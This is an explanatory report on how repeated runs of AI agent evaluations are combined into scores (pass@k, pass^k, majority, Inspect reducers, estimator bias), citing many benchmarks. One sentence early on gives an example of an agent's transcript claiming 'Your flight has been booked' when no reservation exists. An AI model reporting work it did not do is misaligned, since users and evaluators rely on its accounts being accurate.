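# Combining repeated runs of an AI agent evaluation into one result: worst-case, majority and per-run rules

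## Why the same test gives different results on different runs

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) working in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a change to a file, and software executes it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. Researchers and companies evaluate agents by giving them tasks with a checkable result, such as fixing a bug or changing an airline booking, and publishing the share of tasks completed.

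The same agent often completes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next, so evaluators repeat each task. They then have to combine the results, such as three successes and two failures, into one grade per task, and combine the grades of many tasks into one published figure. Some evaluators require success on every attempt, some require a majority, some accept a single success, and some take the average. The choice can change the published figure a great deal even if the agent stays the same.

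### Cases, runs and the two reductions

A *test case*, or case, is one task with its starting environment and pass criterion. A *run* is one complete attempt by the agent at a case, also called a trial, attempt, sample or epoch. A *grader* assigns each finished run a result, which in this report is always success or failure. The grader can be a set of unit tests, a database query, a person, or a second LLM that checks the record of the run against a list of criteria.

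Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run (everything the agent wrote and received) from its outcome (the final state of the environment). For example, a transcript can end with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. The guide also counts the surrounding software, called the harness or scaffold, as part of the agent, so an evaluator who changes the harness but keeps the model is testing a different agent.

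Suppose an evaluator runs ten cases five times each, for fifty results in total. The evaluator first combines the five results of each case into a *case grade*, then combines the ten case grades into the *headline*, the single figure or verdict for the whole evaluation. Every repeated evaluation involves both steps, though with plain averages it is easy to miss that there are two, because if all cases have the same number of runs, the average of the case averages equals total successes divided by total runs, the *per-run success rate*. Under other rules, the first step discards information that the second cannot recover. For example, if a majority of runs is enough to pass, a case with three successes in five gets the same grade as a case with five.

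### A success probability for each case

Under the usual statistical model, the agent has some probability p_i of success on case i, and each run is a draw that succeeds with that probability. We can't observe p_i directly, but if the agent succeeds on C_i of n runs, C_i/n is an estimate of it.

A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of p_i. With p_i = 0.6, five runs produce exactly three successes only about 35% of the time, five successes about 8% of the time, and none about 1% of the time. When p_i is well away from 0 and 1, one should expect a *mixed case*, on which some runs succeed and others fail. With five runs, the results are mixed 94% of the time at p_i = 0.5 and about 5% of the time at p_i = 0.99.

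Milletarì and Kundu (2026) stress in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that p_i, the probability of success on case i, is fixed for a given agent, case and grader. Results can still vary between runs. Because p_i differs between agents on the same case, it doesn't measure the difficulty of the case alone. They also give an example of how an average can hide differences between tasks. If three quarters of tasks have a success probability of 0.2 and the rest have 0.8, the overall rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is not the success probability of either group.

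The model also assumes that the runs are independent. In plain words: for someone who already knew p_i, the result of one run would be no help in guessing the result of another. That requires a clean copy of the environment for every run, with nothing left over from earlier runs and no shared fault, such as an overloaded machine, that hits several runs together. (Steps *within* a run depend on one another heavily, and the model permits this.)

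The probability must also stay the same from the first run to the last. An evaluator who uses a provider's model over the internet cannot be sure that it does. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) points out that the provider may update the model or its servers without changing the name or settings. Runs made in March and May may therefore test different agents.

### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of variation is token sampling. An LLM produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. The probability of token j is exp(z_j/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_k/T) over all tokens k, where z is a token's score. With two candidates whose scores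 differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) note in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, that the random draws in sampling come from a pseudo-random number generator. An evaluator who fixes the generator's seed, the model, the input and the numerical environment can reproduce the same text. Sampling is therefore the one source of variation that an evaluator can in principle remove, by fixing the seed or setting the temperature to 0.

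In practice, setting the temperature to 0 does not make runs identical. Computer arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. An LLM computes its scores from a great many such sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics processor (GPU) multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times returns the same bits every time. On that ground it rejects many engineers' explanation that runs differ because the GPU's parallel cores may finish in a different order each time.

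The lab attributes the differences to batch size. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number in a batch depends on how busy the server is, which is effectively random to a single user. GPU routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which can change the last digit of a result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have nearly equal scores, such a difference can change which one scores higher.

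To measure the effect, the lab sent a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds on a separate test load, compared with 26 for the standard version.

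Serving frameworks have begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but customers of commercial model services can seldom choose them. Yuan, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the number and version of GPUs also change the output at temperature 0, most of all in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text before they answer.

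The environment can also change between runs. Web pages and databases get new content, the date and time change, and a request may time out on one run and succeed on the next. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent any of this. Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots of the environment or recorded tool responses, which work well for a code repository but less well for an agent that searches the live web.

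In tests of customer-service agents, another LLM often plays the customer, and its messages vary from run to run like any LLM output. It can also make mistakes in that role. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with tools and images, one human annotator reviewed 100 conversations and judged that the simulated user had failed in 10 of them. Dropping the scenarios with a failed user did not change the ranking of models, so the failures had a limited effect there. Milletarì and Kundu include this variation in p_i, which is legitimate, but p_i then describes the agent paired with that particular simulated user.

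### Repeating the agent and repeating the grader

The last source of variation is the grader. Unit tests usually return the same verdict on the same code, but LLM judges often do not. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge's verdicts matched its earlier ones about 86% of the time at temperature 1. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, attributes 38% to 100% of the variation in repeated scores, depending on the judge, to the researchers' choice of sampling temperature.

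An evaluator can therefore run the agent again and grade each new run, or grade one finished run several times. The first method gives a spread that combines every source of variation above, while the second gives only the grader's. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, uses the second method to choose a judge, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grading the same 52 submissions four times. Repeated grading shows how far to trust a verdict on a given submission, but not whether the agent would produce a submission of that quality again, so five grades of one transcript still count as one run.

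*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times over 32 cases. Fifteen cases passed a formal check of the final state in all five runs, one failed in all five, and sixteen had mixed results. The formal check accounted for 60.5% of the variation in the overall quality score, so most of the instability came from whether the agent finished the job, and comparatively little from the judge's opinions. Although half the cases were mixed, the overall score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. *AgentLens* deliberately used a mid-range model that would expose such instability, and a stronger or weaker one might well have fewer mixed cases.

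Repeating the grader does not correct a consistent bias. As *LLM Judges as Raters* puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". In *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts labelled 100 agent runs, and by majority vote 44 were successes. The benchmark's default LLM judge passed 34, because it rejected 12 of the 44 successes and accepted 2 of the 56 failures. More runs with that judge would bring the estimate closer to the judge's figure, which is about ten percentage points too low.

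### Where two runs part

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded enough runs to see when repeated attempts diverge. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues from GitHub in which automated tests check the agent's repair. They combined each of three open-weight models with each of two harnesses, and ran each combination on all 500 issues ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0. This produced 60,000 trajectories, each the full sequence of tokens from the model and its tools. The same agent's score differs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs one uses.

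For pairs of runs on the same issue, the team located the first token at which the two differed, which was usually within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0, in a minimal harness that the team wrote, the median position was token 5. Temperature 0 moved it to token 56, and moved the median for Qwen3-32B from token 9 to token 32. The runs therefore split slightly later, but their scores spread at least as widely as before. Closed models also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web development benchmark, repeated its full evaluation three times and found that the standard deviation of its grade was about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.004 for Claude Fable 5.

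Two runs can produce different results even when they start with the same tokens. In one example, Qwen3-32B twice attempted an issue in Django, a Python framework for websites, at temperature 0. The issue asked for a method that lets programmers loop directly over the pages of Django's Paginator class. The first 93 tokens of both runs were the same. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, whose path it had assumed, and the second searched the whole directory. Both reached the right file. The first run failed because it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax. The second read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

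Bjarnason and colleagues interpret this as a cascade, in which the difference at token 94 led to the difference in results. That is plausible, since every later token depends on the earlier ones, but one pair of runs cannot establish it. The first run had the correct file open and made its fatal mistake later, after many other tokens had already differed. Testing the explanation would require restarting the agent many times from each of the two wordings and comparing the success rates. The position of the first difference is a weak measure for a similar reason, since two runs can differ in wording at that point and still go on to do the same work.

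In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) looked for the first step at which two runs on the same question acted differently. They put 739 questions, ten times each, to a deployed Adobe assistant that searches product documentation and writes an answer. This gave 45 pairs of runs per question, or 33,255 in all. An LLM judge set aside the pairs whose answers meant the same, which left 8,092, about a quarter. The first difference was in a search in 43.9% of these pairs and in intermediate reasoning in 17.0%. The most common single difference, at 20.1%, was the number of searches the agent launched in its first round. The exact shares depend on the similarity thresholds the team chose, and it did not try others.

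In another 18.0% of the pairs, the two runs matched at every step except the final answer. In 185 of these pairs, the two answers contradicted each other on a factual point.

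## The rules that turn several runs into one grade

If an agent attempts ten cases five times each and succeeds on 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of its attempts, it completes 32 of the 50 runs. Depending on the rule, an evaluator can report a score of 30%, 64%, 70% or 90%.

| Rule | Grade of a case with five runs | Headline | Question that the headline answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs must pass | 1 if all five succeed, otherwise 0 | 30% | On what share of cases did the agent never fail? |
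| Per-run mean | Successes divided by five | 64% | What share of attempts succeeded? |
| Majority | 1 if three or more succeed, otherwise 0 | 70% | On what share of cases did the agent succeed more often than it failed? |
| Any run may pass | 1 if at least one succeeds, otherwise 0 | 90% | On what share of cases did the agent succeed at least once? |

All four figures are correct. The 64% estimates the chance of success for a user who submits a task once, if the user's tasks resemble the ten cases. The 90% matters to a programmer who can check every result with a test suite and rerun the agent until one passes. The 30% matters to a company that lets the agent handle the same request every day with nobody checking. The 70% is harder to connect to a use. It is the share of cases the agent usually passes, but the agent can still fail a single run of such a case.

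Every rule except the mean can give the same grade to cases with different numbers of successes. If all runs must pass, for instance, a case with four successes gets the same grade as a case with none. The mean keeps the counts in the case grades, but a reader can't recover them from the headline score. An agent that always succeeds on six cases, succeeds twice on a seventh and never succeeds on the other three also scores 64%.

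### The formulas

Suppose the agent succeeds on a case with probability p, and the evaluator makes k independent runs. The chance of exactly i successes is C(k,i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(k−i), where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of k. For three successes in five runs, C(5,3) is 10.

Now let the evaluator pass the case if at least j of the k runs succeed. The chance of passing is the sum of those terms from i = j up to i = k. Three of the rules above are this rule with a particular j:

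- *All runs must pass* sets j = k, and the chance of passing is p^k.
- *Any run may pass* sets j = 1. The case fails only if every run fails, so the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- *Majority* sets j to the smallest whole number above k/2. With five runs, the chance of passing is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The per-run mean has no threshold, and its expected value is p however many runs the evaluator makes. With five runs per case, it always equals the average of the headline figures from the five possible thresholds, because a case with c successes passes exactly c of them. In the ten-case example, requiring at least one, two, three, four or five successes gives headline figures of 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 30%, which average to the per-run mean of 64%.

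The table gives the expected grade of a single case under each rule, for five runs.

| Rule (k = 5) | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| At least four | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Per-run mean | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Majority (at least three) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| At least two | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
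| Any | 0.92 | 0.99 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

An agent that succeeds on each run with probability p = 0.8 has a 33% chance of passing if all five runs must succeed, 94% if a majority must, and more than 99.9% if only one must. The majority rule moves the chance of passing away from one half, so that chance is lower than p when p = 0.4 and higher than p when p = 0.6.

To have a 90% chance of passing a case, an agent needs a per-run success probability of about 0.98 if all five runs must pass, 0.75 under the majority rule and 0.37 if one passing run is enough. The any-run rule therefore separates weak agents from very weak ones but hardly distinguishes good ones, while the all-run rule is useful for comparing good agents and hardly distinguishes weak ones.

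*El Agente Gráfico* (2026) shows how the rule for combining runs can change the score. The paper describes software for scientific agents, which perform calculations such as estimating the acidity of a molecule. The per-run success rate was 0.81 with gpt-4.1 and 0.94 with gpt-5. If one success in ten runs was enough, both models scored 1.00. If all ten runs had to succeed, gpt-4.1 scored 0.11 and gpt-5 scored 0.53.

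The combined result also depends on what counts as a pass for a single run. In those figures, a run passed if its numerical score and its LLM-judge score were both at least 0.90. When *El Agente Gráfico* required a perfect numerical score instead, gpt-5's result for "all of three runs" fell from 0.83 to 0.54, while its result for "any of three" fell only from 1.00 to 0.99.

A rule is fully specified only when k, the number of runs, is stated. At p = 0.8, the chance that all runs succeed is 0.51 with three runs, 0.33 with five and 0.11 with ten. More runs make the all-run rule harder to satisfy and the any-run rule easier, even though the agent has not changed. The majority rule is harder to satisfy when an even number of runs allows a tie, because a tie is not a majority. At p = 0.6, a case passes with probability 0.65 on three runs and 0.48 on four, where two successes are no longer enough.

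### Apply the formula to each case, then average

In the ten-case example, the agent succeeded on every run of 30% of the cases. Raising the overall success rate to the power k underestimates this share, giving 0.64⁵, or about 11%. Under the any-run rule, the observed share is 90%, but the corresponding calculation gives more than 99%.

The shortcut assumes that the agent has the same success probability on every case. Real cases usually differ, and successes are concentrated on the easier ones, so the actual all-run figure is higher than the shortcut gives and the any-run figure is lower. The correct order is to apply the rule to each case and then average the grades.

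Sometimes the shortcut comes close to the published result. For the two models in *El Agente Gráfico*, it gives 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12 and 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54, and the published figures are 0.11 and 0.53. This suggests that each model failed at a similar rate on all the tasks, with few tasks that it always or never solved. Readers can make the same comparison for any evaluation if they know the per-run mean, the all-run figure and k, but the result is only a hint when there are few cases.

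### Thresholds between a majority and all

An evaluator may want a rule that is stricter than a majority but still allows an occasional failure. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on the statistics of repeated evaluation, describes a published version of the "at least j of k" rule called G-Pass@k, which sets the threshold as a share τ of the k runs. With k = 5 and τ = 0.8, at least four runs must succeed, and half of the ten example cases meet that threshold. As τ approaches 0, one success becomes enough, and at τ = 1 every run must succeed.

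A variant called mG-Pass@k averages over all thresholds from one half to one, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a single threshold. In practice, researchers add the G-Pass@k values for every whole number of successes from ⌈k/2⌉ + 1 up to k (⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up), then multiply the total by 2/k. When k is even, the result equals the average exactly. When k is 5, the sum includes only "at least four" and "all five", so a perfect agent would score 2/5 × 2 = 0.8. The ten-case example scores 32% by the sum and 46% by the exact average. Choosing an even k or calculating the average directly avoids this discrepancy.

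### Voting on answers

The majority rule counts passes and failures, and is easily confused with a vote over the agent's answers. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and five runs return 12, 12, 15, 18 and 20. The case fails under the majority rule because only two runs are correct, but 12 wins a vote over answers because it is the most common. If the three wrong runs had all returned 15, then 15 would have won the vote. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) notes that the success of such a vote depends on how the incorrect answers split.

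*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for models that decide which of several candidates a name in a text refers to. The researchers drew ten answers per name and calculated Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, and Maj@k, the expected accuracy of a vote among k answers. In the vote, a two-way tie between the right answer and a wrong one counts as half correct. The gap between the two metrics is how often the right answer was among the k answers but the vote did not select it.

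A company can build a vote over answers into a product because the vote doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. A majority of passes and failures can be computed only in an evaluation, where a grader knows what counts as success. Voting over answers doesn't work for many agent tasks, because the outputs rarely match closely enough to count as the same answer. Two agents can fix the same bug with different code, for example.

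### Where pass@k comes from

The any-run rule is usually called pass@k, and it comes from research on programs that write code. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated pseudocode into C++ by generating candidate translations for each line and searching for a combination that passed a set of tests. They reported the "success rate at B", the share of problems solved within B trials. Each trial consisted of compiling one program and running it on the public tests. With 100 trials, their best method solved 44.7% of the problems, compared with about a quarter for the top-ranked translation alone. Compiler errors from earlier trials guided the choice of later ones, so the trials were not independent runs in the sense used here.

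Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit pass@k to Kulal and colleagues and apply it to independent samples from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python. The obvious method is to draw k samples per problem and check whether any of them passes the tests. Chen and colleagues considered the result too variable. They drew n = 200 samples per problem instead, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

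pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one.

In the ten-case example with k = 2, a case with three successes in five runs has ten possible pairs of runs. Both runs failed in one of those pairs, so the case's grade is 0.9. Averaged over the ten cases, pass@2 is 79%. Putting the observed success rate into the earlier formula, as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.84 for the same case and 76% overall. Chen and colleagues show that this second method gives results that are too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so random error in the estimate of p raises the average value of (1 − p)^k.

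When k equals n, the formula counts a task as solved if any run succeeded. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a study of checks on an agent's proposed actions, runs each task three times in its main experiments. Its pass@3 is the share of tasks solved at least once, and its pass^3 is the share solved all three times. Runs are expensive, so evaluators often choose a k close to n. *Don't Pass@k* warns that this can increase the variance of the result.

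Chen and colleagues also point out that pass@k is the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the unit tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of their 164 problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead chose a single sample without the tests, by highest average token log-probability, Codex-S solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from 100 samples was therefore unavailable to a user who couldn't check the code.

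The best sampling temperature also depended on k. For one model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied samples and only one of them has to be correct. If a paper reports each figure at its own best temperature, the figures come from two different configurations.

### When 1 means harm

So far, a score of 1 has meant success. In a safety test, 1 often means that the agent did something harmful, such as leaking a password. The formulas stay the same, but a higher grade then means a worse result.

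If the ten counts are harmful runs, the agent misbehaves at least once in 90% of cases, on all five runs in 30% of cases, and on 64% of runs overall. Taking the maximum of each case's five scores gives 90% whether the scores record success or harm. This is the *best-case rule* for success scores, because it credits the agent for its best run, and the *worst-case rule* for harm scores, because one harmful run is enough to mark the case as harmful.

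The worst-case rule takes the maximum score if 1 means "harmful" and the minimum if 1 means "safe". Either way, a case passes only if all runs are safe. If each run independently has a 0.05 probability of harm, five runs are all safe with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, and at least one is harmful with probability 0.23. The mean and the majority over an odd number of runs are calculated the same way under either scoring, and only the label changes. For example, a mean of 5% harmful becomes 95% safe.

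Readers therefore can't tell whether a rule labelled "maximum over five runs" is strict or lenient unless they know what a score of 1 means. Mistakes are most likely when one evaluation records both kinds of score, such as whether the agent finished the job and whether it broke a rule. If the evaluator takes the maximum of each, the report combines the agent's best work with its worst behaviour, possibly from different runs. If both maximums are 1, the agent may have finished the job and broken the rule in every run, or it may never have done both in the same run.

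### How Inspect applies the rules

Evaluators often choose a rule through a software setting. Inspect is a widely used evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its documentation calls a case a "sample", a run an "epoch" and a rule a "reducer". UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains that Inspect first combines the epochs of each sample into a case grade, then applies a metric across samples to produce the headline.

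UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists nine built-in reducers:

| Reducer | Grade given to a case |
|---|---|
| `mean` (default) | Average of the scores |
| `median` | Middle score |
| `mode` | Most common score |
| `majority` | Score held by more than half of the runs, otherwise no grade |
| `max` | Highest score |
| `pass_at_k` | Estimated chance that at least one of k runs succeeds |
| `pass_k_k` | Estimated chance that all k runs succeed |
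| `at_least_k` | 1 if at least k runs succeed, otherwise 0 |
| `collect` | No single grade; keeps the list of scores |

In `pass_at_k`, `pass_k_k` and `at_least_k`, the evaluator replaces the final k with a number, as in `pass_k_5`. No built-in rule takes the minimum score. To grade five pass/fail runs by the worst one, an evaluator can use `at_least_5` if 1 means success, or `max` if 1 means harm.

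On five pass/fail runs, `median`, `mode` and `majority` always agree. They differ when no result has more than half of the runs. If two of four runs succeed, the median is 0.5 and the mode is a tie, while `majority` returns no grade. When more than two scores are possible, there may be no majority even without a tie. If four runs score "correct", "correct", "partial" and "incorrect", the mode is "correct", but `majority` returns no grade because only half of the runs are "correct".

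In UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, `majority` counts ungraded runs in the total. Two passes, one failure and two ungraded runs produce no majority, because two is less than half of five. The default `mean` ignores ungraded runs. In an example from UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a case with one correct run and one ungraded run gets a grade of 1.0.

A case without a grade is left out of the headline score, which can raise or lower that score. If ten cases are run four times each, and five have a majority of passes, two have a majority of failures and three are tied, `majority` leaves out the ties and gives 5/7, or 71%. The score falls to 5/10, or 50%, under `at_least_3`, which counts the ties as failures.

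Inspect uses the same reducers to combine several LLM judges' grades of one run, but the default for doing so changed on 2 September 2026, according to UK AISI's *Changelog*. Before then, the most common grade won, and the order of the judges settled ties. A grade now needs a strict majority, and a run without one goes ungraded. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* explains that `mode` requires only a plurality, while `majority` requires more than half. Someone who repeats an old evaluation with a newer version of Inspect could therefore get a different headline result even if the judges give the same grades.

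Raising the number of runs can also loosen the grading rule. If a user raises the count by giving Inspect a plain number, the task's original reducer stays in place. A task that specifies five runs and `at_least_5` requires every run to succeed, but if a user asks for ten runs, only five must succeed. For a case with a 0.6 probability of success on each run, the chance of passing rises from 8% to 83%. `pass_k_5` avoids this problem because it estimates the chance of five successes in five runs, however many runs there are. With eight successes in ten runs, `at_least_5` gives a grade of 1 and `pass_k_5` gives 0.22.

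An evaluator can request several reducers for one set of runs. For the ten-case example, `at_least_5`, `mean`, `majority` and `pass_at_5` would return all four headline results in the table at the start of this section without rerunning the agent. Some metrics skip the reducer and use the individual runs. If the evaluator chooses `mode`, the same log can show 70% from Inspect's accuracy metric, which uses the ten case grades, and 64% from its frequency metric, which uses the share of all fifty runs that were correct.

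In some places, such as the list of past evaluations, Inspect shows only one number. By default, this is the first metric of the first score, which can be the wrong figure if, for instance, the first metric is a standard error or the first scorer is only a quick sanity check. Since 30 August 2026, evaluators have been able to choose the figure with the `headline_metric` setting, which can specify the scorer, score, metric and reducer. If they leave out the reducer, Inspect uses the first matching score, whatever its reducer. The order of a list in the configuration may then determine whether the ten-case example appears as 30% or 90%.

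If any part of the `headline_metric` setting matches nothing in the results, for example because it is misspelt, Inspect logs a warning and continues with the default. It also logs the headline figure it used, along with the metric and reducer. Readers need access to this log to check which rule produced a published percentage.

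## Worst-case rules: every run must succeed

In capability tests, the worst-case rule is usually pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k independent runs of a case succeed, averaged over cases. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench*, along with a benchmark for customer-service agents.

In τ-bench, the agent works for an online shop or an airline. It gets a written company policy and tools to read and change a database, and it talks to a customer, played by GPT-4. The customer follows an instruction that the agent can't see, such as to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the single correct outcome and checks that the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed. There are 115 shop cases and 50 airline cases.

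Yao and colleagues argue that pass@k suits code generation because unit tests can verify a program, so more attempts help to find a correct one. A customer-service agent has only one chance with each customer and may hold millions of conversations, so its operator needs it to handle the same request successfully every time. Yao and colleagues meant pass^k to measure whether the agent can do this across different conversations about the same request. They ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation between runs presumably came from the customer's wording.

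GPT-4o, the strongest of the twelve models tested, succeeded on 61.2% of runs in the shop and 35.2% in the airline. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. These models are long out of date, but later benchmarks adopted the measure.

### Two ways to calculate pass^k

The direct way to measure pass^8 is to make eight runs of each case and count the cases with eight successes. An evaluator who has made ten runs can choose from 45 different groups of eight, and the estimator in τ-bench uses all of them. If c of n runs succeeded, C(c,k) of the C(n,k) possible groups of k runs contain only successes, so the grade of the case is

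C(c,k) / C(n,k).

If c is smaller than k, no group qualifies and the grade is 0. If k equals n, the grade is 1 when every run succeeded and 0 otherwise.

This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the evaluation is the true value, p^k. Suppose a group of k runs, chosen before anyone knows the results, scores 1 if all of them succeed and 0 otherwise. All k runs succeed with probability p^k, so the group's expected score is p^k. The estimator is the mean of these scores over every possible group, so its expected value is also p^k. This holds even though the groups overlap, because the expected value of a mean is the mean of the expected values even if the terms depend on one another.

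The obvious shortcut is to estimate p as c/n and raise it to the power k. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a short guide for developers, gives (c/n)^k as the formula for pass^k. For eight successes in ten runs and k = 8, the two methods disagree widely:

- Unbiased: C(8,8) / C(10,8) = 1/45 ≈ 2.2%
- Plug-in: (8/10)^8 ≈ 16.8%

Both formulas give the chance of drawing k successes in k random draws from the n runs, of which c succeeded. The unbiased formula, c/n × (c − 1)/(n − 1) × … with k factors, gives the chance when runs are drawn without replacement. The plug-in formula gives the chance when each run is put back after it is drawn, so the same success can count several times. If a case has both successes and failures, removing a success lowers the share of successes among the remaining runs, so the plug-in estimate is higher whenever k is above 1. Since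 the unbiased estimate is right on average, the plug-in estimate must be too high on average.

The plug-in and unbiased estimates are close when n is much larger than k. The developers' guide uses the example of 70 successes in 100 runs with k = 3, where the plug-in estimate is 34.3% and the unbiased estimate is 33.9%. With 7 successes in 10 runs, the plug-in estimate is still 34.3%, but the unbiased estimate falls to 29.2%.

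In the ten-case example, with five runs per case, the two methods give these headlines:

| k | Unbiased pass^k | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 49% | 52% |
| 3 | 40% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 41% |
| 5 | 30% | 38% |

Only three of the ten cases passed all five runs, so the 38% in the last row isn't the share of cases that did.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth on a single case. Suppose that p is exactly 0.8, so the true pass^8 is 16.8%, and the evaluator makes ten runs:

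| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12% | 0% | below 2% |

The unbiased estimate is 0% with fewer than eight successes, 2.2% with eight and 100% with ten. It is 0% or 2.2% more than 60% of the time, and 100% about one time in nine. Its average is still 16.8%, while the plug-in estimate averages 28.7%. Over several hundred cases, the unbiased formula's errors largely cancel, but the plug-in's don't because it overestimates on average.

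### Eight runs are not eight users

Pass^8 concerns eight runs of one case, with the same request, policy and starting database, so neither figure is the chance that the agent will satisfy its next eight customers, who would each bring their own request. If each request were a random draw from the τ-bench shop cases, GPT-4o would satisfy all eight customers with probability 0.612^8, or about 2%. That is far below its pass^8, because eight random requests will usually include a hard one.

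*Pass@k vs Pass^k* confuses the chance that an agent completes k different tasks with pass^k, the chance that it completes the same task k times. It gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time, and calculates the chance of completing three consecutive rebooking requests as 0.7³ = 34.3%. This is a sound estimate for three different customers if their requests are random draws with that average success rate. The same agent's pass^3 could be anything from 34.3%, if it is equally likely to fail on every request, to 70%, if it always fails on the same requests and never on the others.

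Real customers also behave in more ways than simulated ones. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, gave simulated users different personalities, such as confrontational, or polite but easily distracted. On one task, the pass rate was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. The experiment had only 19 conversations for five tasks and four personalities, about one per combination, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. Repeating a case with one type of user can't show how the agent would treat other types, however many runs the evaluator makes.

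### Scores in 2026

Thinkingbox-Bench, from Microsoft, closely follows the design of τ-bench. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 workflows at five invented companies: a retailer, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consultancy's IT and personnel desk. The agent has a company policy and a set of tools, and has to ask a simulated user for missing details. A run fails if the final database has a wrong or extra change, or lacks a required one. The researchers ran every workflow 20 times with each of 18 models, or 10,140 runs per model.

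| Model | Per-run success | Published pass^20 | Cases with 20 successes | Cases with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 82 (16.2%) | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.4% | 102 (20.1%) | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
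| Grok 4.3 | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0 (0%) | 274 |

With k = n = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of workflows that succeeded in all 20 runs. The published figures are higher for most models because Li and colleagues used the plug-in formula. GPT-5.4 passed all 20 runs on 25.2% of the workflows, but its published pass^20 is 30.6%. Grok 4.3 has a published pass^20 of 0.7%, although it completed no workflow in all 20 runs.

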